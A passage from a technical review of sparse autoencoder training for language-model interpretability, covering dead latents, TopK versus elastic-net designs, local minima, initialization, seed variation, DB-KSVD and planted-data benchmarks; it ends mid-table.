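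The last term, a penalty on squared activations, encourages latents with similar decoder directions to share activation. Suppose two latents have the same decoder direction and their activations must sum to 4. With equal weights, the codes (4, 0) and (2, 2) have the same L1 penalty, but the sum of squares is 16 for the first and 8 for the second. The squared penalty therefore keeps both latents in use, whereas a TopK SAE can come to use only one and let the other die. Chaudhry and colleagues also say that their design penalizes highly active latents more strongly. The weights in the formula penalize those latents less, so any such effect must come from the squared term.

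They compared the new design with TopK on planted data, on layer 3 of Pythia-70m and on layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B. The planted rows are for the strongly correlated directions. Each cell gives TopK first and the elastic net second:

| Data | L0 | Dead latents | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | about 16 | 97.7% / 40.9% | 0.470 / 0.507 |
| Planted | about 32 | 96.5% / 41.0% | 0.547 / 0.665 |
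| Pythia-70m | 16.0 / 18.2 | 2.3% / 6.6% | 0.680 / 0.632 |
| Pythia-70m | 32.0 / 33.9 | 13.9% / 1.3% | 0.760 / 0.719 |
| Pythia-70m | 128.0 / 127.5 | 12.0% / 3.1% | 0.904 / 0.854 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.0 / 34.5 | 88.0% / 55.4% | 0.505 / 0.199 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.0 / 68.8 | 80.2% / 45.0% | 0.580 / 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 127.8 / 125.8 | 80.3% / 39.3% | 0.656 / 0.469 |

On the planted data, fewer dead latents went with lower error. At an L0 of 32, the TopK SAE had only about 36 live latents out of 1,024, so it used nearly all of them on every input. The elastic net had about 604 live latents. When the planted directions were uncorrelated, the elastic net had no dead latents but explained slightly less variance than TopK, a difference that Chaudhry and colleagues attribute to the squared penalty.

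On both language models, the elastic net explained less variance than TopK at every L0. On Pythia-70m at the lowest L0, it also had more dead latents. On Llama, it had far fewer dead latents but much higher error.

### Why the Llama result does not show that dead latents are harmless

The two designs differ in much more than their dead latents. TopK minimizes squared error alone, while the elastic net also has two penalties that lower its activations. The GPT-4 scaling law gives an idea of how much these other differences matter. At an L0 near 64 on Llama, the elastic net had about 72,000 live latents and TopK about 26,000. According to the scaling law, 2.8 times as many latents should reduce the reducible term by 18%. Even if all of TopK's FVU of 0.42 were reducible, that would lower FVU by only about 0.075. The elastic net's FVU was 0.18 higher, so its other disadvantages must have added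 between 0.18 and 0.26.

The squared penalty may account for a large part of this. On Llama, Chaudhry and colleagues kept λ₂ at 10⁻⁴, a value they had chosen on Pythia-70m. In the loss as printed, this would lower a single latent's activation by a negligible 0.02%. But the squared errors they report are so small that they must be averages over the entries of the activation, not sums. If the training loss used the same average, the penalty would count 4,096 times as much relative to the error on Llama. The best activation for a single latent would then be its true strength divided by

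1 + 2 × 4,096 × 10⁻⁴ = 1.82

On Pythia-70m, with 512 entries per activation, the divisor would be only 1.10. Dividing TopK's reconstructions by 1.82 would reduce their explained variance from 0.58 to about 0.46, most of the way to the elastic net's 0.40. This calculation relies on a guess about how the training code computes the loss, and it ignores overlap between latents, but it would explain why the elastic net falls much further behind TopK on Llama than on Pythia.

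TopK also ran without its usual protections against dead latents, which are AuxK and an encoder copied from the decoder. Chaudhry and colleagues deliberately left out auxiliary methods to equalize training compute and to see whether the elastic net could work without them. But isolating the effect of dead latents would require comparing this TopK SAE with one that has AuxK, since the two would have almost the same loss.

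The training budget of about 400 million tokens may also have favoured TopK. The elastic net had more live latents, so each one got less training. At an L0 near 64, a live latent fired about 390,000 times on average in the elastic net, compared with about a million times in the TopK SAE. Longer training might therefore narrow the gap.

If some of the inactive latents represent rare concepts, as Chaudhry and colleagues suggest, they account for very little of the average error. On Llama, a latent counted as dead after about 41 million tokens without firing. If all 59,000 dead latents in the elastic net at an L0 near 64 represented rare concepts and each fired once in that many tokens, they would add only 0.0014 active latents per token to the current 68.8.

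Comparing layers instead of designs would not isolate the effect of dead latents either. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) found that SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B have more dead latents when the activations have a lower effective rank, which measures roughly how many directions the variance is spread over. Activations confined to fewer directions may also be easier to reconstruct, so a layer with many dead latents could have a low error for unrelated reasons.

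### Costs that the average error hides

Rare concepts have little effect on the FVU. Suppose a concept appears once in a million tokens, and leaving it out of the dictionary adds a squared error on that token equal to a tenth of the activations' variance. The omission raises the FVU by 0.0000001. A dictionary could lack 100,000 such concepts and have an FVU only 0.01 higher, but it would be useless for finding any of them.

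Simon and colleagues point out that a dictionary of 32,000 latents with 70% dead can represent at most 9,600 concepts. Each live latent may then have to combine several concepts, which the SAE was meant to avoid. On ESM3, a protein language model, an SAE trained on activations with the mean removed recovered more biological concepts than an ordinary SAE with a dictionary four times as wide. More than 80% of latents were dead in some of ESM3's layers, and at that rate the wider dictionary would have had fewer live latents than the narrower one.

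Keeping latents alive doesn't guarantee that they are useful. With AuxK on, the two encoders that Naihin and Stambler compared had equal error and no dead latents. But the best single latent for a labelled concept, such as the language of a text, identified that concept with an average accuracy of 81% in the cosine SAE and 67% in the ordinary one. Many of the latents found only in the ordinary SAE responded mainly to the length of the activation.

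Dead latents also waste compute, because the encoder calculates a pre-activation for every latent on every token, even for latents that never fire. By the estimate above, a million-latent SAE with 90% dead reconstructs no better than a healthy one with 105,000 latents. The narrower SAE needs about a tenth of the compute per token. It also needs fewer tokens, since Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens to convergence on GPT-4 grows roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents, so a tenfold increase in width takes about 4.5 times as many tokens. Training the wider SAE to convergence could therefore take about 45 times as much compute for the same error.

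Widening the dictionary is a poor way to compensate for dead latents. When Naihin and Stambler tripled the width of an ordinary SAE at equal L0, the share of dead latents rose from 77.4% to 89.4%, so the number of live latents grew by a factor of only about 1.4.

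## Does training get stuck in poor solutions, and does the starting point matter?

An SAE with no dead latents can still be badly trained. Gradient descent moves downhill from its starting point and stops where the gradient is zero, even if a much better dictionary exists elsewhere. The shape of the loss determines whether training can get stuck this way and how much worse the resulting dictionary would be.

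### A loss that is convex only in parts

Training can't get stuck in a poor solution when the loss is convex, because any point where the gradient is zero is a global minimum. The SAE loss is not convex, because the encoder and decoder weights multiply each other. For a single latent with encoder weight w, decoder weight d and an input of 1, the squared error is (1 − dw)². This is zero at w = 2, d = ½ and at w = ½, d = 2. If it were convex, it would also be zero halfway between these points, but there both weights are 1.25 and the error is (1 − 1.25²)² ≈ 0.32.

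If either w or d is fixed, however, the error is a parabola in the other. Mathematicians call such a function biconvex. Tang and colleagues proved in December 2025 that the SAE loss is piecewise biconvex. Each piece is a set of encoders that activate the same latents for the same concepts. Within a piece, the activations depend linearly on the encoder weights, so the loss is convex in the encoder when the decoder is fixed, and vice versa. This guarantee doesn't extend across the border between two pieces, where some latent switches on or off.

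Their proof uses an approximate loss that counts only inputs containing a single concept. The approximation is good only if each of the n concepts appears on at most one input in n, so that an input contains about one concept on average, whereas SAEs on language models typically use tens of latents per token. But biconvexity doesn't depend on the approximation. If the set of active latents is fixed separately for every token, the same argument applies to the full squared error.

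Biconvexity guarantees less than convexity does. A partial minimum is a point that can't be improved by changing only the encoder (within its piece) or only the decoder. A local minimum is a point that no small change can improve, including changes to both at once. A partial minimum need not be a local minimum, even with a single latent. At w = d = 0, the error is 1. Changing only w or only d leaves it at 1, so this point is a partial minimum. Raising both to 0.1 lowers the error to 0.98, so it is not a local minimum.

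### Two inputs and one live latent

In the first section's example from Tang and colleagues, the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first of two competing latents fires on both inputs, and the second is dead. The first latent has encoder direction (1, 1) and decoder direction (½, ½), so the errors are (½, −½) and (−½, ½). Each error has a squared length of ½, so the loss is 1, although a loss of 0 is possible.

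The decoder's gradient is zero because it is proportional to the sum of the two errors, weighted by the activations, and that sum is zero. The encoder's gradient is also zero because it depends on how far each error points along the decoder direction, and both errors are at right angles to that direction. The second latent gets no gradient either, because it never fires.

Tang and colleagues present this as a latent that is stuck because it mixes two concepts. The mixing isn't what keeps the loss at 1, though. With one live latent, the SAE multiplies its input by a matrix of rank one, and the matrix it should match is the 2×2 identity. The best rank-one fit to that identity has a squared error of 1, whichever direction it takes:

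| Direction of the live latent | Error on (1, 0) | Error on (0, 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71), both concepts equally | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1 |
| (1, 0), first concept only | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A latent that represents only the first concept does no better than one that mixes the concepts. The loss is stuck at 1 because the second latent is dead.

The mixed solution is a local minimum, since a small change to the second latent's weights won't let it outcompete the first. But the loss is flat along one path, on which the first latent turns gradually from the mixed direction to (1, 0). At (1, 0), the first latent no longer responds to the second input, so the second latent can take over that input with even a slight positive response. Random variation between training batches could move the SAE along this path, but the average gradient does not.

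The mixture also depends on the two inputs being exactly equally common. If the first is twice as common, it counts double in the loss. The best decoder for the encoder (1, 1) is then (⅔, ⅓), with a loss of 1.33. The encoder's gradient is no longer zero, so training turns the latent towards the more common concept until it represents only that concept, and the loss falls to 1. In this case, no solution that mixes the two inputs is a partial minimum.

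This contradicts a more general theorem in the same paper, which states that every workable assignment of concepts to latents has a partial minimum with positive loss if some latent covers two or more concepts. The proof checks the encoder's gradient only along the encoder's current direction, so it omits the perpendicular component that separates the two inputs here. The theorem also requires at least as many latents as concepts, with one latent responding to each concept. If one latent covers two concepts, at least one other latent must therefore be dead. Every poor solution the theorem describes thus involves dead latents, which resampling and AuxK can address.

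### Stuck with every latent alive

Training can also get stuck when no latent is dead. Suppose an SAE has three latents, one of which may fire at a time, and four inputs:

(1, 0.1, 0, 0), (1, −0.1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1)

The first two inputs are variants of one concept, and the last is slightly rarer than the others. If each latent represents one of the first three inputs, those inputs have no error, and the fourth has an error of 1 because no latent responds to it. A better SAE would represent both variants with one latent in the direction (1, 0, 0, 0), with an error of 0.01 each, and use the spare latent to represent the fourth input. Its total error would be about 0.02.

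Training can't reach the better solution in small steps. To cover part of the fourth input, the third latent would have to tilt towards it, by ε in the encoder and δ in the decoder. This adds δ² to the error on the third input and changes the error on the fourth by about ε² − 2εδ. If the two inputs were equally common, the sum would be (ε − δ)², which is never negative. Because the fourth input is rarer, any tilt raises the loss. The same is true of the other two latents, so the current solution is a local minimum, with about 50 times the necessary error. Resampling and AuxK wouldn't help, because every latent fires regularly.

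Nobody knows how common this is in SAEs on language models. Such a dictionary would contain pairs of nearly parallel directions (here with a cosine of 0.98) while some other concept has none. Such pairs do occur, but they can also be a good use of latents if the two variants differ enough.

### Counting local minima

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* that SAE losses have many more local minima than the loss of a variational alternative, VAEase. A standard variational autoencoder adds random noise to each latent and learns how much to add. Latents that the decoder doesn't need become pure noise, but the decoder then has to ignore them on every input. VAEase multiplies each latent by one minus its noise level, so a latent can be pure noise on one input, where it is multiplied by zero, and carry information on another.

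The argument compares the VAEase and SAE losses in a very simple case with only one data point. The width equals d, the number of entries in the activation. The decoder directions are known and at right angles, training learns only a scale for each, and the encoder can be any function. The VAEase loss then has a single minimum, apart from changes of sign, while the SAE loss can have 2^d local minima, which would be about 10^154 for Pythia-70m, where d is 512.

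The number is so large because the directions are at right angles, so each latent poses a separate problem with two solutions, off and on. For one latent with activation z, decoder scale w and a target of 1, the loss might be

(1 − wz)² + 0.2|z| + 0.1w²

The last term penalizes large decoder weights. One minimum is at z = w = 0, with a loss of 1. The other is near z = 0.93 and w = 0.96, with a loss of 0.29. Raising both values from 0 to 0.1 increases the loss to 1.001, because the penalties increase by more than the reconstruction error falls. Each of d latents can be at either minimum, which gives 2^d combinations.

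The count of 2^d minima depends heavily on the decoder's scale being free. Many SAE training methods fix every decoder vector at length one. With w = 1, the loss above becomes (1 − z)² + 0.2|z|, which is convex, so an L1 SAE in this setting would have only one minimum. A penalty on the number of active latents, as in JumpReLU, still gives two minima per latent. In a real SAE, each latent also has to fit millions of tokens at once, and training on the others can still update a latent that is off on one of them. We also can't infer from a large number of minima how much their errors differ.

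On about 2.1 million activations from a Pythia model, VAEase had 12% less reconstruction error than a TopK SAE (39.5 against 45.1) with fewer active latents (22.5 on average, against 30). Lu and colleagues count a latent as active if it is above a cut-off they choose after training, so the latents below it may still contribute a little. VAEase also differs from the SAE in its noise, its loss and how it switches latents off, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer local minima.

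### The encoder's starting direction and scale

SAE training usually starts from random decoder directions and an encoder copied from them. For a TopK SAE with 32,768 random unit-length directions in 768 dimensions and k = 32, copying gives a calculated FVU of about 0.74 before any training, because the 32 latents that respond most strongly are those whose decoder directions best align with the activation. If the encoder directions are instead random and independent of the decoder, the active latents add vectors unrelated to the activation, and the calculated FVU is about 1.48, which is worse than predicting the average.

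The effect on the final error is less clear. Gao and colleagues credit the copied encoder, together with AuxK, with keeping latents alive, so a lower error after starting from it could come entirely from having more live latents. Showing that the starting point itself leads to a better solution would require comparing SAEs with equal numbers of live latents.

The encoder's scale matters most for ReLU SAEs. With zero biases, about half of all latents fire at the start. With 32,768 latents in 768 dimensions and encoder vectors of length one, the active latents produce a reconstruction about 32,768/(2 × 768) ≈ 21 times too long. An encoder about 22 times smaller would correct this. The overshoot is proportional to the width, which is probably why Conerly and colleagues warned in 2024 that the error at the start of training grows with width. A TopK SAE largely avoids the problem because only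 k latents are active at any width. In the example above, shrinking the encoder by about a third would lower the initial FVU only from 0.74 to 0.67.

### Starting inside the active subspace

Random directions are a poor match for activations that vary in only some of the available dimensions. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* reports that attention outputs have an effective rank of only about 60% of the full dimension, compared with about 90% for the residual stream and MLP outputs. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, keeping 39% of the attention output's dimensions was enough to recover over 99% of the model's prediction loss, whereas the residual stream required 97% of its dimensions.

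Active Subspace Initialization, the method that the paper proposes, places the starting directions where the activations vary:

1. Collect a large sample of activations and subtract the mean.
2. Use a singular value decomposition to find the directions along which they vary most, and keep the top d_init of them as the columns of a matrix V.
3. Draw random decoder directions and project them onto this subspace, replacing W_dec with VVᵀW_dec.
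4. Set the encoder to the transpose of the result.

For an activation that lies entirely in the subspace, the projection changes what the decoder adds but not the latents' initial responses, because the parts it removes are at right angles to the activation. If the subspace has 60% of the dimensions, a random direction without the projection has about 40% of its squared length outside the subspace, and every latent that fires adds this outside part to the reconstruction as error.

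On attention outputs with 4,096 entries, the share of dead latents fell rapidly as d_init was lowered from 4,096 within a certain range. The squared error and the increase in the model's prediction loss fell too, in experiments with three seeds each. For SAEs with a million latents on Llama 3.1 8B, the paper reports that dead latents fell from 87% to below 1%. That run also replaced the Adam optimizer with SparseAdam, which updates only the weights that receive a gradient, so the drop can't be attributed to the starting point alone.

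Lower error again coincides with fewer dead latents. According to the GPT-4 scaling law, raising the share of live latents from 13% to 99% would by itself cut the reducible term by about 28%. The results suggest that starting in the subspace keeps latents alive, but they don't show that it also leads live latents to better directions.

Tang and colleagues go further and keep some latents near known directions throughout training. Their method, feature anchoring, adds a penalty for moving away from those directions. On image embeddings from the CLIP model, they anchored 30 latents to the average embeddings of image classes. In a TopK SAE, this raised the average cosine between a class direction and the closest learned direction from 0.52 to 0.85. Anchoring a few directions can therefore greatly change what an SAE learns, but these cosines don't measure reconstruction error, and the penalty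 itself biases the loss somewhat.

### What changes from seed to seed

To test how much the starting point matters, Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs that differed only in their initial weights. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then paired the latents of the two SAEs to maximize the average cosine similarity between partners, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

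By this measure, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents, compared with 30% for the wider SAEs on Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. Some of these unmatched latents had clear meanings, so a single SAE misses recognisable concepts that SAEs trained from other seeds represent.

The training recipe also affects how many latents SAEs trained from different seeds share. Wider dictionaries and larger values of k reduce this overlap, and SAEs trained with an L1 penalty share more latents than TopK SAEs do. Longer training increases the overlap, which suggests that some of the difference between seeds comes from stopping too early rather than from settling in separate minima. Paulo and Belrose attribute the rest to the non-convex loss.

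A trained SAE can also still reflect its starting weights. Balagansky and colleagues reported in 2024 that, in a collection of SAEs trained on Gemma 2, many latents match between adjacent layers. Paulo and Belrose later learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, and they think the match probably depends on that shared seed.

Two SAEs can have different latents and the same reconstruction error. Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius one, and an SAE has three latents, only one of which may fire at a time. Its lowest possible FVU is 0.29, which it reaches when the three latents' directions are 120 degrees apart. Turning all three directions by 60 degrees gives a second SAE with the same FVU. Each direction in the second SAE has a cosine of only 0.5 with the closest direction in the first, so the two SAEs share no latents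 by the 0.7 criterion.

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this on a larger scale in 2026. In a synthetic model, SAEs from different seeds recovered the same low-dimensional subspaces but divided them into different latents. In language models, the unstable latents mostly fired rarely and responded to surface features of the text. These latents describe structure that SAEs from other seeds also recover but divide differently, so they aren't simply failures of training.

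### How much error differs between solutions

Far fewer studies report how much the error itself varies across seeds, but those that do find little variation. For Chaudhry and colleagues' TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m at an L0 of 16, explained variance ranged only from 0.679 to 0.681. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) likewise reports that its training runs in layers 2, 6 and 10 were robust across two seeds. That test is slightly broader than Paulo and Belrose's, because the seed also determined which data the SAE saw.

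The range on Pythia-70m corresponds to an FVU between 0.319 and 0.321, so picking the best seed instead of the worst would remove less than 1% of the error. Training several SAEs and keeping the best one to get a better reconstruction is a waste of compute.

Similar errors across seeds show that many solutions are about equally good, but even the best seed could be far from the best possible SAE. The error is a sum over thousands of latents, so random differences in how well each one trains largely average out. Suppose that each of 4,096 latents independently has a 50% chance of getting stuck, and that together the stuck latents add 0.1 to the FVU. The number of stuck latents would then vary by only about 1.6% from seed to seed, which would change the FVU by about 0.0016. That is similar to the observed range, even though nearly a third of the error in this example is avoidable.

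### A different optimizer

A different kind of optimizer may not share the failures of gradient descent. Before SAEs, researchers usually learned dictionaries by alternating between finding the best codes for a fixed dictionary and improving the dictionary for those codes. K-SVD, introduced in 2006, is a well-known method of this type. *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) made it fast enough for language model activations.

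DB-KSVD finds the codes with matching pursuit, a greedy search. It picks the dictionary direction with the largest inner product with the activation, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats on what is left until it has used k directions. It updates the dictionary one direction at a time. For each direction, it collects all the activations that use it and computes the errors that would remain without it. It then replaces the direction with the first singular vector of those errors, which accounts for as much of them as a single direction can. Neither step uses gradients or a learning rate.

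The original algorithm updates one direction at a time, using all the data for each update. DB-KSVD updates many directions in parallel and works on batches of 65,536 activations. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 directions and k = 20, a full run takes about eight minutes. Valentin and colleagues estimate that the original algorithm would take more than 30 days. They used 2.6 million activations and saw no further improvement with more. SAEs are commonly trained on hundreds of millions or billions of tokens.

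They evaluated the dictionaries on six measures from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, using Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M. With 4,096 directions on Gemma, DB-KSVD beat the standard ReLU SAE on almost every measure except how well a language model could explain individual latents. Apart from that measure, it was roughly level with newer designs, including BatchTopK SAEs with a Matryoshka loss. Five of the six measures concern how useful the latents are and the sixth is the loss recovered, so none of them measures squared error.

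Valentin and colleagues did measure reconstruction directly on image embeddings from DINOv2, a vision model from Meta. They compared DB-KSVD with TopK SAEs at a width of 4,096 and used matching pursuit to find the codes for both, so that the comparison would depend on the dictionaries alone:

| Embedding size | k | Explained variance, SAE | Explained variance, DB-KSVD | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
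| 384 | 16 | 0.749 | 0.801 | 21% |
| 384 | 32 | 0.812 | 0.875 | 34% |
| 384 | 64 | 0.866 | 0.942 | 57% |
| 768 | 16 | 0.747 | 0.765 | 7% |
| 768 | 32 | 0.794 | 0.817 | 11% |
| 768 | 64 | 0.833 | 0.874 | 25% |

These scores average the explained variance over the entries of the embedding, so they can differ somewhat from one minus the FVU. DB-KSVD scored highest in every row, and its lead was larger at the smaller embedding size and at higher k.

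Some of DB-KSVD's gain may be out of reach for any SAE, however well trained, so the gains are not a clean measure of how far SAE training fell short. DB-KSVD allows negative strengths, and about half of its strengths were negative, compared with about 5% for the SAEs. A direction that can be used with either sign can replace two ordinary latents. By the GPT-4 scaling law, doubling the width at k = 32 cuts the reducible error by about 11%. That would account for the whole gain at the larger embedding size, but not for the 34% gain at the smaller one. DB-KSVD also learned its dictionary for use with matching pursuit, while the SAEs learned theirs for use with a linear encoder and a threshold.

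Valentin and colleagues interpret the SAEBench results differently. Since two completely different optimizers score about the same, they suggest that both may be close to the theoretical limits of the problem. The similar scores do make it less likely that a weakness peculiar to gradient descent greatly lowers SAEs' scores on these measures. But they don't show that either method has found the best dictionary, because both can get stuck in the same places. In the example with four inputs and three latents, K-SVD would stop exactly where gradient descent does, because matching pursuit finds no direction that responds to the fourth input, and each direction is already the best one for the inputs that use it.

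The DB-KSVD dictionaries also seem to have room for improvement. At a width of 4,096, many directions were almost identical to another in the same dictionary, especially at small k. Some of these pairs may separate useful variants, but others probably waste a direction that could have represented something else. The Matryoshka version of DB-KSVD had fewer such pairs, although it recovered slightly less of the loss.

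The theory that Valentin and colleagues cite doesn't supply a limit to compare with either. It guarantees that a greedy search finds the right code if

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

where μ is the largest cosine, ignoring sign, between any two directions in the dictionary. For 4,096 directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, μ can't be lower than about 0.014, so even an ideal dictionary has this guarantee only up to k = 36. With two nearly identical directions, μ is close to 1, and the guarantee covers no more than a single active direction. Codes can still be good without it, but the formula gives no lower bound on the reconstruction error. Tang and colleagues propose a way to get one. Algorithms for biconvex problems exist that can certify how far a solution is from the global minimum, and they list applying these to SAEs as future work.

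## Do autoencoders still fail when the data are known to be sparse and linear?

SAEs often miss the true directions even in planted data, which are built from known directions so that the linear representation hypothesis holds. However, an SAE can miss these directions and still have a low reconstruction error, and training sometimes lowers the error by moving the dictionary further from them.

### What planted data can prove

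Suppose the planted activations contain no noise, the SAE has one latent for each true direction, and its L0 equals the average number of active directions. The true dictionary with the true strengths would then reconstruct every activation exactly, so any remaining error comes from the encoder limit, loss bias or search failure. A narrower SAE or a lower L0 makes some error unavoidable.

Four planted datasets, all without added noise, differ in how well they meet these conditions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench, and Tang and colleagues built the Linear Representation Bench. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) packs many directions into a small space. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses directions at right angles to study the choice of L0.

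| Dataset | True directions | Dimensions | Active on average | Latents in the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthSAEBench | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 4,096 |
| Linear Representation Bench | 1,000 | 768 | 10 | 16,000 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 3,200 |
| *Sparse but Wrong*, larger model | 50 | 100 | 11 | 50 |

### SynthSAEBench

SynthSAEBench imitates several complications that researchers expect in language models. It generates each activation in four steps:

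1. Draw one random number per direction, with weak correlations between them. A direction fires if its number exceeds a threshold, which sets how often it fires. The intended rates follow a power law, from 40% of samples down to 0.05%.
2. Apply a hierarchy to 10,880 of the directions, arranged in 128 trees. A child can fire only if its parent does, and only one child of the same parent can fire at a time, as with breeds of dog.
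3. Draw the strengths, which average between 4 and 5, and make each child stronger or weaker along with its parent.
4. Add up the active directions, multiplied by their strengths, and add a constant offset.

The directions overlap somewhat: a typical one has a cosine of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs on 200 million samples each, with L0 between 15 and 45 and five seeds per setting. The matching pursuit SAE has no separate encoder and finds its codes with the same greedy search as DB-KSVD.

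None of the SAEs recovered the true directions perfectly. One test treated each latent as a detector for the direction it matched best and gave it an F-score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of true firings it detects. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with a peak of about 0.88. Logistic regression probes, trained with the true labels on the 4,096 most frequent directions, averaged 0.974. Each probe is a linear function with a threshold, and an SAE encoder computes the same kind of function for each latent, so the encoder's simple form can't explain why SAEs detect these directions less well than the probes do.

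In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on the same benchmark, paired each SAE's decoder directions one-to-one with true directions, and averaged the cosines of the pairs. The averages ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. These are far better than chance, but many of the learned directions must be mixtures of true directions or fail to match any of them.

Some of this shortfall comes from the SAE's width. With a quarter as many latents as true directions, an SAE can often reduce its squared error by letting one latent cover parts of several directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't regard this as a flaw in the benchmark, because they think a narrow SAE should still find clean directions. They conclude that the bottleneck is SAE designs and training, not the representation hypothesis. That holds for the quality of the latents, but it doesn't show that the reconstruction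 error is avoidable, since the SAE with the lowest error at this width may also have latents that mix directions.

Dead latents are clearer evidence of poor training, since rarity can't explain them on this benchmark. BatchTopK SAEs also had them at an L0 of 15, though fewer than Matryoshka SAEs. These latents still fired, but far too rarely to be useful, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take as a sign that training settles into poor local minima. Matching pursuit SAEs had no dead latents at any setting, and dead latents weren't a problem for L1 SAEs as long as the penalty rose gradually at the start of training.

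### Does lower error go with better recovery?

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on SynthSAEBench and published both explained variance and recovery, which they measured as the average cosine between a true direction and the closest learned one:

| SAE | Explained variance, k = 20 | Recovery, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | Recovery, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
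| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

They present these results as more evidence that reconstruction can be good while recovery is poor. The absolute numbers support this, since BatchTopK at k = 100 explains 89% of the variance with a recovery below 0.5. But the eight SAEs rank almost identically on the two measures, with only BatchTopK and JumpReLU at k = 100 in a different order, so someone who picked the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error would also have picked the best dictionary.

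In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true features best but had poor explained variance, while matching pursuit SAEs had the best explained variance but recovered the features poorly. In the other study, Matryoshka SAEs came last in recovery. The two teams used different training settings and recovery measures, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave each nested part of their Matryoshka SAEs its own auxiliary loss. These conflicting results are a reason not to attribute either ranking to the design alone.

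Matching pursuit chooses latents one at a time, which removes much of the interference that limits an ordinary encoder, so its lower error is expected. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which makes the directions overlap more, explained variance fell for every other SAE but rose for matching pursuit, even though it recovered the directions less well. A more capable encoder can evidently use accidental overlaps between directions to reconstruct activations without learning the directions themselves.

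### A crowded space with the right width and L0

In the main planted experiment of Korznikov and colleagues, the SAEs had enough latents, with 3,200 for 3,200 independent directions. The SAEs' target L0 was 20, which matched the true average number of active directions. In the simpler version, where all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. Only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent.

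In the second version, some directions fire on 6% of samples and others only about once in 300,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

These percentages weight every direction equally, but the error depends on how often each one fires. If the recovered directions are the most common ones, the frequency distribution implies that 7 to 9% of the directions account for 50 to 59% of all firings, and 43% account for about 99%. The TopK dictionary would then cover nearly everything that contributes to the error, but TopK reconstructs no better than the others.

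The encoder limit is the likely reason. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, an absent direction picks up interference from the 20 active ones. In the version with equal frequencies, this interference has a standard deviation of about 0.47, compared with a typical true strength of 1. By this estimate, more than 50 absent directions respond more strongly than a typical active one on each sample. A single linear layer with a threshold can't separate the absent directions from the active ones, even with a perfect dictionary. TopK also must keep exactly 20 latents when the true number varies, but this would leave less than a tenth of the variance unexplained.

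A crowded space also makes it easy to reconstruct activations with the wrong directions. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest to any given vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with that vector, so subtracting the vector's projection onto that direction removes about 12% of its squared length. If each of 20 successive directions removed the same fraction of what remained, only about 8% of the squared length would be left, even though the directions had nothing to do with how the vector was made.

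TopK's success shows that gradient descent can find the true directions in the simpler version. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents in every sample, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. The other SAEs' failure doesn't prove that any of their reconstruction error was avoidable, because with such a restricted encoder, a wrong dictionary may reconstruct the data as well as the right one.

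### Zero error without the true directions

Tang and colleagues give a more extreme example, an SAE trained on four planted directions that reached nearly zero loss without recovering any of them. A case with two concepts and three latents shows how this can happen. Let x₁ and x₂ be the strengths of the concepts, whose directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1):

| Latent | Activation | Decoder direction |
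|---|---|---|
| A | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | (½, ½) |
| B | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | (½, −½) |
| C | ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | (−½, ½) |

For the input (1, 0), A and B both have an activation of 1, and the reconstruction is (½, ½) + (½, −½) = (1, 0). The same calculation gives zero error for any other pair of strengths. Yet no decoder direction has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with either concept.

This SAE needs two active latents to reconstruct an input that contains one concept. If only one latent could be active, exact reconstruction would require its decoder direction to match the concept's. The zero-loss condition that Tang and colleagues prove allows solutions with extra active latents because it doesn't limit how many can be active. An L0 that is too high also allows them.

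Their Linear Representation Bench tests recovery on a larger scale. The directions fire independently, each on 1% of samples, and no two have a cosine above 0.1. Recovery here means that an encoder direction has a cosine above 0.95 with the true one:

| SAE | Recovered | Recovered with anchoring | Average best cosine | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
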